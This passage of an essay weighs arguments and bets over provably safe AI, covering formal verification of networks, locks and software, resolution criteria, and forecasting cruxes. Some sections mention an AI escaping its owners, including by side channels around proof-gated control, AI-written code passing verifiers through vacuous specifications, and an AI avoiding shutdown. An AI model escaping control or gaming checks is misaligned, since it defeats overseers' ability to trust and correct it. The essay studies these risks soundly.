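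Hatfield-Dodds answers that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, so a proof about a device covers too little. He calls the specifications required for biology "wildly past the state of the art". Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are "theoretically fundamental, and not merely practical". Part of Young's case, from work still in progress, is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

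Even if that result stands, it is about the hardest cases and does not determine whether someone can verify a particular lock by a particular year. Proof search is also intractable in the worst case, yet AI systems have become good at it. Omohundro usually replies to such arguments that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

In August 2024, Omohundro claimed that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary human experience. A critic made a more specific offer, to bet against this claim "at pretty high odds", expecting to find some common experience that depends on physics nobody yet understands. A third participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, agreed with Omohundro about the physics but said they probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

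This bet about fundamental physics would have been a bad way to settle the dispute, because either result was compatible with either view of guarantees. The critic objected that engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often choose them by measurement because they can't derive them from the underlying theory. On this view, a complete theory of particles would not help much with a proof about a bridge. Omohundro could answer that a proof can rely on a conserved quantity such as energy, without simulating every particle. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy limits how far it can move. The two sides disagree about whether similar shortcuts exist for useful machines under attack.

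The physical claim separates the two sides better than any other. Omohundro and Ammann affirm it for at least some systems, while Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson expect serious trouble even with simple ones. The lock bet is the clearest recorded case of two people putting money on opposite sides of this claim.

### Researchers will verify neural networks

Skeptics have attacked this claim more than any other, although Ammann, Tegmark and Omohundro do not hold it. Researchers have still tried to prove properties of networks, and one attempt has influenced what proponents now say.

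In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task is small enough to check completely, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some stated figure.

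Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument showing that a certain calculation on the weights of any such network never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, which the researchers carry out on the particular network. The general argument is short, so the amount of calculation is a good measure of the whole proof's length.

The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs, and each extra number in the list would multiply that count by 64. To find a shorter calculation, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. A network gives each number in the list a share of its attention and copies whatever it attends to. The share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so the largest number usually dominates. Using this structure, the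 researchers showed that it was enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs replaced more of the network with a simple description and assumed the worst case for the rest.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
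| Use the full explanation of the network and assume the worst about the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cheaper approximations of two components | about 2 million | 28.3% |

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and usually guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the simple description matched the network more closely.

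The researchers call the main obstacle compounding structureless noise. The simple description of each component leaves out a small error. In the real network these errors do not build up much, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When the researchers approximated several components separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to practically nothing. The network had only a single layer and lacked several parts of an ordinary transformer. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors, which would be easier to find but would no longer protect against the worst case.

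In October 2025, Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI, judged this work to be "approximately a negative result" and the last real chance of verifying neural networks in the time that matters. In his view, proofs of this kind would take far too much compute for a modern transformer, since even for a toy network on a toy problem, the compute required grew only slightly more slowly than cubically. He states this growth in terms of the network's internal width, while the paper states it in terms of the number of different tokens, 64 in this case. He now regards applying formal methods to the learned component itself as a nonstarter.

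"Negative" slightly overstates the result, since the experiment did produce valid and useful proofs, though only for toy models. But Dougherty's reading seems sound as a forecast for the next few years. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model, and the short proofs were already much weaker for models with one layer.

### Project 3 and the argument about intervals

The lock was one of two projects that Hatfield-Dodds cited by number when he offered to bet. The other was project 3, a library that would formally specify all the popular statistical and machine-learning methods "with a range of provable bounds on behavior". He predicted that nobody would achieve this with nontrivial bounds, because graphics processors don't always behave identically and number formats vary.

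The problem with the processors comes from rounding. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and has to add 100, 4 and 4. If it starts with 100 + 4, it rounds 104 to 100, and adding the other 4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 100 gives 108, which it rounds to 110. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in an order that can change from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

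Omohundro thought this was an annoyance, not a real obstacle, since a proof can work with ranges for the rounded numbers, as it can for the sizes of a lock's parts. For methods that involve chance, a proof can bound the probability of failure. A critic replied that for a real language model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the ranges would grow until they excluded nothing. As an illustration, if each layer of a network at worst doubled the width of a range, a range one millionth wide could grow wider than 1 after twenty layers.

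The critic pointed out that ranges become useless even for tiny networks on toy tasks. This happens because the weights carry out the algorithm imperfectly, as Gross and colleagues also found, and not because of rounding. For large models, the critic would assume that rounding errors are random, since no enemy normally controls them. But the critic thinks an adversary who did control the order of addition could steer a model's behaviour dangerously. This is awkward for both sides, because a skeptic can reasonably accept the assumption of random errors for everyday use, but a proof against a very capable adversary could not rely on it.

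Omohundro then conceded that trying to bound the behaviour of transformers might not be fruitful, and returned to the plan of having the AI write ordinary code with a proof. He wrote that if the AI cannot do that, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

Nobody in the thread took the bet on project 3, and its wording would have made it hard to judge. Hatfield-Dodds presumably added the word "nontrivial" because anyone can prove that a failure probability lies between 0 and 1, but he did not say how tight a bound would have to be. The result would also have depended on the method chosen. Proving useful bounds for fitting a straight line to data would not be much of an achievement, and after this exchange Omohundro probably would not have bet on useful bounds for a large language model.

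### Operators will deploy AI only behind such checks

The argument over intervals had moved from whether anyone can verify networks to whether anyone would agree to do without them. The critic replied that Omohundro's plan is nearly certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if operators apply it to every potentially dangerous use, even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the plan uncompetitive.

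Proponents mostly say that operators *should* accept such checks, and seldom predict that they will. In another talk, Tegmark proposed making advanced AI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without such bounds. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted worldwide standards under which powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof. A forecast about deployment is therefore partly a forecast about legislation. If a government imposed the rule, operators would comply even if the skeptics were right about the burden. Without such a rule, the plan might fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

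Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper makes one prediction that engineers could test. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, and that this gives them no advantage once learning is over. They therefore expect ordinary verified code containing the same algorithm to perform about as well, whereas Hatfield-Dodds expects it to perform much worse. Tegmark has since conjectured that an AI system can turn a larger fraction of its knowledge into code as it becomes more intelligent. He and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that possibly only a system at the level of human intelligence could do this well, and that by then it may be too late.

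In a toy example from Tegmark's group, an automated process examined a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The group then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. This doesn't count against the skeptics' position, because people could always write a program for addition. A test would need a task on which networks beat every hand-written program, such as translation, which Tegmark and Omohundro mention themselves. Nobody has a formal specification of a good translation, so the proof would have to cover some narrower safety property while a judge compared quality by ordinary testing. The two sides should give clearly different probabilities that someone will produce a program that passes both parts.

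### Where Dougherty now stands

Dougherty's views show how poorly the old labels now match the claims. He has given up on verifying networks but still advocates formal methods. He wants to use AI to verify infrastructure such as SSH, the program administrators use to control remote computers, and he thinks a hardened power grid could slow down an AI system that had escaped its owners. He would also let an AI system affect the world only by submitting code with proofs that it meets a specification. He grants that a sufficiently capable system would probably escape this arrangement through a *side channel*, a route such as timing or electrical leakage that the proof does not describe.

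So he defends proof as one layer of protection among several, because attackers can still exploit the specification–world gap and side channels. He is optimistic only about specifications for certain kinds of software, especially programs that compute an output without interacting with anything else. For human values, and even for mechanical engineering, he expects a strong optimiser to find and exploit whatever the specification left out. He notes that Omohundro disagrees and would rather try to close the specification–world gap.

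If Dougherty is right about mechanical engineering, the lock is a poor use of resources. On this point he is closer to Hatfield-Dodds than to Omohundro. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification alongside experiments and other techniques, "whatever actually works in practice", so he and Dougherty might well give similar odds on most milestones for verified software. We would learn less from a wager between them than from one between Dougherty and Omohundro, who are nominally on the same side. Anyone looking for an opponent should ask which of the five claims a person affirms before asking which camp they belong to.

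### Sorting the two project lists

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their 2023 paper with a list of challenge problems, and Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of fourteen projects a year later. Most of the items would make bad wagers, which is not a fault, because both lists were meant to invite research. The table sorts the fourteen projects and eleven of the challenge problems by how much someone would have to add before a judge could rule on them.

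| | Challenge problems of 2023 | Projects of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest additions | Large database of programs with specifications and proofs; recovering a known algorithm from a trained network | Translation between formal languages; unpickable lock |
| Several blanks to fill | Fully automated verification; proven bounds for probabilistic programs; provable tamper detection; provably valid sensors | Bounds for machine-learning methods (project 3); safety of one domain against a specified adversary; provable hardware; small demonstration networks |
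| Too vague | Verification for quantum computing; automated interpretability; framework for provable hardware; framework for provable governance; hardware that is easy to inspect | Better ways to write specifications; formal specifications for every engineering discipline; formal models of security; formal model of mechanical engineering; library of reusable specifications; development process for guaranteed safe AI; digital twins; coordination and governance |

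The vague items describe work with no clear end point. For instance, the formal model of mechanical engineering is supposed to capture "all the elements that today's engineers use". A critic could always name a missing element, and a supporter could always reply that the model included the important ones. Narrowing such an item, for example to a proof about a single named type of bearing, could give it an end point, but the result would be a new milestone with its own difficulties.

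Of the items with blanks, project 6 has the most useful form. It asks for a demonstration that an adversary with stated capabilities cannot push a designed system into a stated unsafe state. Whether the result means anything depends on which system, capabilities and unsafe state are chosen. Everyone will expect success if the adversary can only press the buttons on a vending machine and the unsafe state is that the machine dispenses two drinks for the price of one, but hardly anyone will if the adversary can do anything that physics allows. The useful choices lie between these extremes, where Omohundro would expect to succeed and Hatfield-Dodds would not.

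An item can also be easy to judge but uninformative. Suppose the translation project required a tool to convert a thousand named Lean theorems into Dafny code that Dafny accepts. A judge could settle that in an afternoon, but AI proof writing has advanced so far that both sides should expect success. Both should also expect success on a database of verified programs. Recovering a known algorithm from a network is a fair test of interpretability, but the paper's example is Quicksort, a standard sorting method. Success with it would be little evidence that interpretability can recover knowledge nobody has yet managed to write as code.

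The items most likely to divide the two sides have a physical part and an adversary. They include the lock, tamper detection, valid sensors and one of the suggested demonstration networks, a provably secure camera system. The camera shows how much the wording of a claim can matter. Both sides would welcome and expect a proof that its software encrypts every image, but a proof that the images show what was in front of the lens would also have to deal with an attacker who holds up a photograph.

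## Writing down what counts as a verified system

The outcome of a bet on the secure camera would depend on how the resolution condition defines "verified". Engineers use the word for a single routine, a library or a whole product. If the bet doesn't define it, a judge can only guess which of these the parties meant.

### The clairvoyant test

Forecasters find words like this by asking whether a clairvoyant, who can see every future fact, could answer the question without making a judgement call. If she couldn't, the wording needs work. *'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, attributes this test to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about a company that runs driverless taxis. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting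 a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

The milestone "By the end of 2026, AI agents will have built a formally verified ZIP program" already has a candidate. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how the blogger had a Claude agent attack the program in April 2026. The blogger first removed the proofs and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs.

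About 106 million runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code. They did reveal a buffer overflow (an error that lets data spill into neighbouring memory) in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. They also revealed a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

When someone described this as finding real problems in formally verified code, Weissenbacher (2026) objected that both problems were in unverified code, though he granted that the crash was arguably an exception. Both had the same facts, and even a clairvoyant who knew those facts could not say whether a verified ZIP program existed in April 2026, or whether it had failed.

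The test rules out vague conditions but not trivial ones. "Lean will accept a theorem about a ZIP program" passes, even though a one-line theorem about an empty file would satisfy that condition. Some conditions also cannot pass completely. The lock bettors left an arbiter to decide what counted as "picking", and most bets about physical objects will leave some questions to an arbiter, but the parties can still decide in advance which ones.

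### What the condition has to state

The table lists six things to settle before a bet starts, with possible wording for the ZIP program.

| Part of the condition | Possible wording for the ZIP program |
|---|---|
| The artefact | The program as users download it, including the archive reader, in one named version for one named type of processor |
| The property proved | Decompressing restores the original, the compressed file follows the published format, and no archive can crash the program or make it write outside its memory |
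| The environment or adversary | Any file up to one gigabyte, including files that an attacker has made |
| The trusted base | The Lean proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and nothing else |
| Who re-checks the proof | A person whom neither side employs, who rebuilds everything from the source and lists every axiom |
| What happens if it later fails | The skeptic wins if anyone demonstrates a crash or memory error within twelve months; the result is neutral if the cause lies in the trusted base |

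It is easy to be vague about which artefact has to be verified. For example, a bet on the operating-system kernel seL4 could be a bet on several different things. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because its developers have not verified every configuration. According to the seL4 website, some of the proved properties also hold only on some platforms.

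The property is hard to settle because nobody can look up the right answer. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can confirm that a specification is correct. Asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program should return 1, 2, 3, 4 for one user, but 1, 3, 4 for another who wants every repeated number gone. A wager has two users, who will want opposite readings once the result is in, so they need to agree on examples like these beforehand. Even tiny functions can cause arguments. Let's Prove Leftpad collects verified versions of a function that pads text to a given length. In Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), the project's maintainer mentions an article arguing that most, if not all, of these versions have bugs.

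Experts also disagree about what well-known properties require. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified programs that keep copies of the same data on several machines. They changed seven lines of one program, IronFleet, so that its servers no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the changed program still passed verification. A request that the network delivered twice could then take effect twice. Fonseca and colleagues called this a bug in the specification. IronFleet's developers replied that linearizability, the property they had proved, did not in their view require each request to be carried out exactly once, and that they had known about the omission.

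Every proof also assumes an environment. Chapar, another of the three programs, relied on a network that neither loses nor repeats messages. But it sent its updates over UDP, which can do both, so some users could read out-of-date values. If a bet had specified an ordinary internet connection, this would clearly have counted as a failure. If the environment includes an attacker, the condition has to state what the attacker can access, what they know and how long they have.

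seL4's developers have set a good example of how to document a trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, including correct boot code, hardware that nobody has tampered with, and no device that bypasses the processor and overwrites the kernel in memory. The developers also admit that one assumption is false. Their hardware model leaves out some channels through which secrets can leak, so the confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks. A skeptic who reads this list before betting can decide what odds she wants, which she can't do if the proponent adds an assumption each time something breaks.

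Someone independent should then run the proof again. Fonseca and colleagues found that when the prover used for IronFleet crashed, the build tool reported any program as verified, even one with a false assertion. Proof checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a bogus proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq).

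Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that honest developers would exploit such a bug by accident. This is less reassuring when an AI system is searching for anything the checker will accept. The person re-checking a proof should therefore first submit a false theorem, to make sure the set-up rejects it, and repeat the check with a version of the software released after the deadline.

### Meeting the condition trivially

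A program that compresses nothing could satisfy the main theorem about lean-zip. If its compression and decompression routines both copied their input unchanged, running one after the other would still restore the original file. The real lean-zip does compress files, and its proofs also cover the compression method.

AI-written programs often have even fewer requirements to satisfy. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 164 small tasks, ten times each, using another team's published method. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true of the output, so the verifier checked such things as whether the program would finish, but not whether it did the task. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The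 99.1% acceptance rate is therefore not the share of programs proved correct. The model followed the example in the published prompt, which had no postcondition either.

A postcondition can also require almost nothing. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system required every verified program to refer to the specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests.

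Reviewers can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because nothing requires the result to include the shared elements.

Researchers have measured how often this happens in different ways, so their figures are not comparable:

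- In *A benchmark for vericoding*, people inspected a small sample of successful outputs by hand. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) puts the share of specifications that were too weak at roughly 9%, with another 15% badly translated from another language.
- *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny. Weak specifications account for 60 of them and trivial ones for only 4.
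- For *AxDafny* (2026), an AI judge flagged 14 of 250 specifications as not matching their problems, and the developers corrected them before release.
- *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) rates 169 of 188 AI-written specifications as correct or defensible.

A judge should expect near misses more often than empty specifications, and near misses are harder to spot. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code in Lean, found that Claude's specifications more often omitted requirements than included wrong ones. It also found vacuous clauses in the benchmark's own reference specifications. A bet that relies on a published benchmark will inherit such faults unless someone checks for them.

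Lahiri recommends testing a specification on examples before anyone writes the program. The specification is *sound* on those examples if it accepts every correct output, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered outputs. For example, a specification for finding the elements shared by [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should accept [2, 3] and reject [2], [2, 3, 4] and the empty list.

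The parties to a wager are well placed to do this, because the skeptic has a strong incentive to think of cases like the empty list. They could give the judge a sealed set of examples so that a builder couldn't tailor the specification to them, although the judge would have to discard any unfair ones. An easier test is to submit programs that do nothing useful. *AxDafny* reports that no placeholder program satisfied its specification, and neither did any program altered to return a constant or empty output, in the 234 cases where that change was possible.

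A strong theorem may also rest on something unproved. A condition can ban "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing step, but a project can instead declare the missing step as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. A project can also add a bad axiom by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé imagine a programmer who means to declare a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom is contradictory and can be used to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. They suggest proving separately that such a number exists, which is possible for 10 but not for 0. Lean and Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so the condition can require that the list contain only standard ones.

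Finally, a team can choose an easy target. It could verify a ZIP program's checksum routine and announce that it has verified a component of the program. Or it could prove that the whole program always stops, a real theorem that no skeptic doubted. To prevent this, the proponent can ask the skeptic before the bet which theorem about which program would surprise her.

### When a verified system fails

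A system might fail after a team has met the condition. A milestone could require "no failures" or only "no failures within the proof's scope". Past failures of verified systems show how each wording would have worked.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three verified systems they studied. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified parts to the disk and the network. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. A one-year sample of reported bugs from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence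 that the proofs worked where they applied.

One of the eleven bugs is hard to classify. A server running Verdi, the third system, crashed when another machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function exhausted the memory set aside for it. The developers had generated that function from verified code, but their proof did not cover memory use. IronFleet is hard to classify for a different reason. The study found no crashes or wrong answers in its servers, so it would have met a "no failures" criterion, even though its tools could have accepted a broken program.

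CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, shows a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers by generating random programs and comparing how the compilers translated them. The testers found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Errors in CompCert's unverified front end made it produce wrong code, but the testers found no errors in its verified optimisation passes. They did find errors in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. Other researchers later found that CompCert 2.4 mistranslated a program split between two files, so that it printed 2 instead of 0. The existing proof did not cover files compiled separately and then joined.

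We can classify some seL4 failures before they happen. If someone recovered a secret by timing the kernel, or a cosmic ray changed a value in memory, the system would have failed in a way the proof doesn't cover.

The cryptographic library libcrux is the most contentious case. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), also describes an error in fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction. The error silently corrupted SHA-3 digests, the short fingerprints that other parts of the library depend on.

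Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, answered that "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software (2026) replied with three bugs, two in a mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. In a preprint, Kobeissi now counts four in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong specification of multiplication that undermined proofs resting on axioms. Because the paper is a preprint and he is a party to a bitter dispute, a judge would want someone else to confirm the bugs. Even then, a defender of the library could argue that code matching a wrong specification is still verified code.

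| System | What failed | "No failures" | "No failures within the proof's scope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Specification and tools, but not the servers | Met | Met, if the developers' reading of the property is right |
| Verdi and Chapar | Crashes, lost data and wrong answers | Missed | Met, unless memory use counts |
| CompCert | Wrong code, mostly from the front end | Missed | Met |
| seL4, in the imagined cases | Secrets leaked through timing, or memory changed by a cosmic ray | Missed | Met |
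| lean-zip | Runtime and archive reader | Missed | Met |
| libcrux | Unverified code, and according to Kobeissi also specifications and proofs | Missed | Disputed |

Neither wording separates the two sides well, because both would expect most large systems to miss the first and meet the second. "Within the proof's scope" is also nearly true by definition, since a proponent can describe almost any failure as a broken assumption.

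A better condition specifies the failures that matter to users and lists every excuse that will be accepted. The table for the ZIP program does this for crashes and memory errors. The overflow in the Lean runtime would count as a failure because the runtime is not on the list of trusted parts. A faulty processor would make the result neutral. A proponent who thinks this is unfair can ask to add the runtime to the list, and the skeptic can ask for better odds in return.

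### Testing a probability bound

Some guarantees allow for failure. The verifiers that Dalrymple and colleagues describe may establish only that the probability of harm is below some bound, so a bet may depend on whether that bound holds in practice.

Suppose someone claims that a delivery drone fails in at most 1 of every 10,000 landings. If the real probability of failure is *p* and the landings are independent, the chance of *n* landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

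(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. A drone with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of landing *n* times without a failure. Confirming a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 landings without a failure. At ten minutes each, these landings would take nearly seven months of continuous testing.

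A single failure would spoil this test. A drone whose real failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than claimed, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 landings. The parties can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one or two failures.

| Failures allowed | Landings needed to confirm 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a drone ten times better than claimed passes |
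|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

They have to choose the row before the test begins. Otherwise, the proponent could keep extending the test after each failure until the figures looked good.

Refuting a bound takes fewer landings than confirming it if the bound is badly wrong. Suppose the claimed bound is 1 failure in 1,000 landings, and the drone makes 1,000 landings. If its failure rate is exactly at the bound, the chance of *k* failures is close to *e*^−1/*k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (and 0! is 1). Adding this up for 0 to 4 failures gives about 99.6%, so five or more failures have about a 0.4% chance. Confirming the same bound would take about 3,000 landings without a failure.

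If the drone fails once in 100 landings, the test will produce at least five failures 97% of the time. The tester can stop at the fifth, which will come after about 500 landings on average. But if the drone fails once in 500 landings, twice the claimed rate, the test will detect the higher rate only about 5% of the time.

Refutation is the only practical test for very strong claims, because nobody will run the three billion landings needed to confirm a bound of one in a billion. The parties can bet on whether a fixed number of trials will refute the bound, but it remains unconfirmed if the trials don't refute it.

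All these calculations assume independent trials under the conditions the guarantee covers. If wind causes drone crashes, a thousand landings on one calm morning are closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones. The condition should therefore state how the tester will choose the weather, sites and loads.

### Why the statistics fail against an adversary

As Omohundro pointed out, an attacker looks for the cases nobody tested. Once he has found an input that makes the system fail, he can use it every time, so a failure rate that was close to zero in testing becomes 100%.

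The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code in 106 million runs, but those runs were not independent samples of ordinary use, because fuzzers look for unusual inputs on purpose. If they had been, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 35 million. Even a valid limit would offer little assurance to a user under attack. An archive triggers the overflow in the Lean runtime only if its header gives a size within 24 bytes of 2^64, or about 18 billion gigabytes. Ordinary users might never come across such a file, but an attacker needs to make only one, and it can be as small as 156 bytes.

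A trial against attackers can instead measure effort. The condition might require that three named experts, given the source code and a month to work, fail to break the system. Their failure would be evidence that the system is hard to break, and stronger evidence if they are skilled and well paid. But it would not give an upper limit like 3/*n*, because the next expert may try something the first three did not think of.

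A probability can still be meaningful if the randomness comes from the defender's side, as in Omohundro's idea for a lock that reveals nothing about its key. If such a lock has a thousand possible keys, a judge can test it by choosing a new one at random for each trial and allowing one guess, while the attacker follows a fixed method. If the attacker succeeds much more often than one time in a thousand, the lock is revealing information about its key. Otherwise, the judge has learned only about that method, and the parties have to rely on the proof for methods nobody tried.

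## Setting the scale and the date

A bet on a verified lock could require it to withstand an expert for an hour, a month or a year. A judge could easily apply any of these conditions, but both sides may expect the lock to last an hour and doubt that it would last a year. The table gives three versions of a lock milestone due by the end of 2029. The probabilities are illustrative and don't come from real proponents or skeptics.

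| What the proof covers, and what the lock has to withstand | Proponent | Skeptic | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard picks, for an hour | 95% | 90% | about 0.007 bits |
| Any tool that enters through the keyhole, for a month | 60% | 15% | about 0.16 bits |
| Any attack that leaves the lock undamaged, for a year in a well-equipped laboratory | 5% | 1% | about 0.011 bits |

Every milestone has two likelihood ratios, one for success and one for failure. If the laboratory lock succeeds, the ratio is 5/1, which raises an undecided observer's confidence in the proponents from 50% to 83%. Success for the keyhole lock has a ratio of 60/15, or 4, and raises it to 80%. But the observer gives the laboratory lock only a 3% chance of succeeding, and its failure would lower their confidence only to 49%. For the one-hour lock, failure is the more informative but less likely result. It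 would lower the observer's confidence to 33%, but they give it only a 7.5% chance, and success would raise their confidence only to 51%.

Expected information combines the size of each movement with its probability. If an observer gives the proponents a probability *q* of being right, the observer's uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

*H* is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the observer is certain. The expected information is the uncertainty before the result minus the average uncertainty after it. For the keyhole lock, the observer has a 37.5% chance of ending at 80%, where *H* is 0.72, and a 62.5% chance of ending at 32%, where *H* is 0.90. The average is 0.84, so the observer expects to gain 0.16 bits, about 25 times the expected gain from the one-hour lock and 15 times that from the laboratory lock.

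These figures assume even starting odds. An observer who initially gives the proponents a 10% chance would expect to gain only about 0.07 bits of information from the keyhole lock. Even the best of the three milestones leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved, so one lock is unlikely to end the dispute.

### Asking what would change people's minds

The calculation requires asking each side for its probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, has tested two ways of finding questions that matter to people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

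The first was a structured debate in April and May 2023 between 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for *cruxes*, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. For each crux, they forecast the risk twice, once assuming the answer would be yes and once assuming it would be no.

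The institute scored the cruxes with two measures. *Value of information* (VOI) is how far a person expects the answer to move their own forecast. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how far the answer is expected to bring the two groups' forecasts together. Suppose a proponent gives a 70% chance that engineers will one day obtain useful guarantees for power grids, and a skeptic gives 10%. If the keyhole lock succeeds, the proponent would move to 80% and the skeptic to 44%. If it fails, they would move to 55% and 4%. The gap of 60 points would shrink to 36 after a success or 51 after a failure. With a 37.5% chance of success, the expected gap is about 45 points, so learning the result would close about a quarter of the original gap on average.

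The real cruxes did much worse. One of the best the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. This crux was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The most informative questions for one group were also mostly different from those for the other. So, as far as these participants could tell, most of the disagreement about 2100 did not come from different expectations about the years before 2030.

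Formal guarantees should be an easier subject, because a claim about locks is much closer to a testable result than one about human extinction. But someone who uses a lock as evidence about power grids has the same difficulty, and the quarter in the example is probably generous. The bettors can find out how much the lock result would change their views on power grids by asking each other for both conditional forecasts before they sign. If the proponent would still say 70% about power grids after the lock fails, the bet is only about locks, however much the two sides disagree about whether the lock will succeed.

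*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's second method, which starts with interviews. The researchers asked 21 AI experts and a few highly skilled generalist forecasters which nearer events would change their views. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight forecasters then estimated how much the answers would tell them about one ultimate question. That question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). On average, the interview questions that resolved by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

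This is encouraging evidence for interviewing people before writing milestones. But the comparison was with popular questions that nobody had selected for their bearing on extinction. The scores are also based on eight people's estimates of how much they would change their minds, and such estimates can be wrong.

### How large verified systems have been

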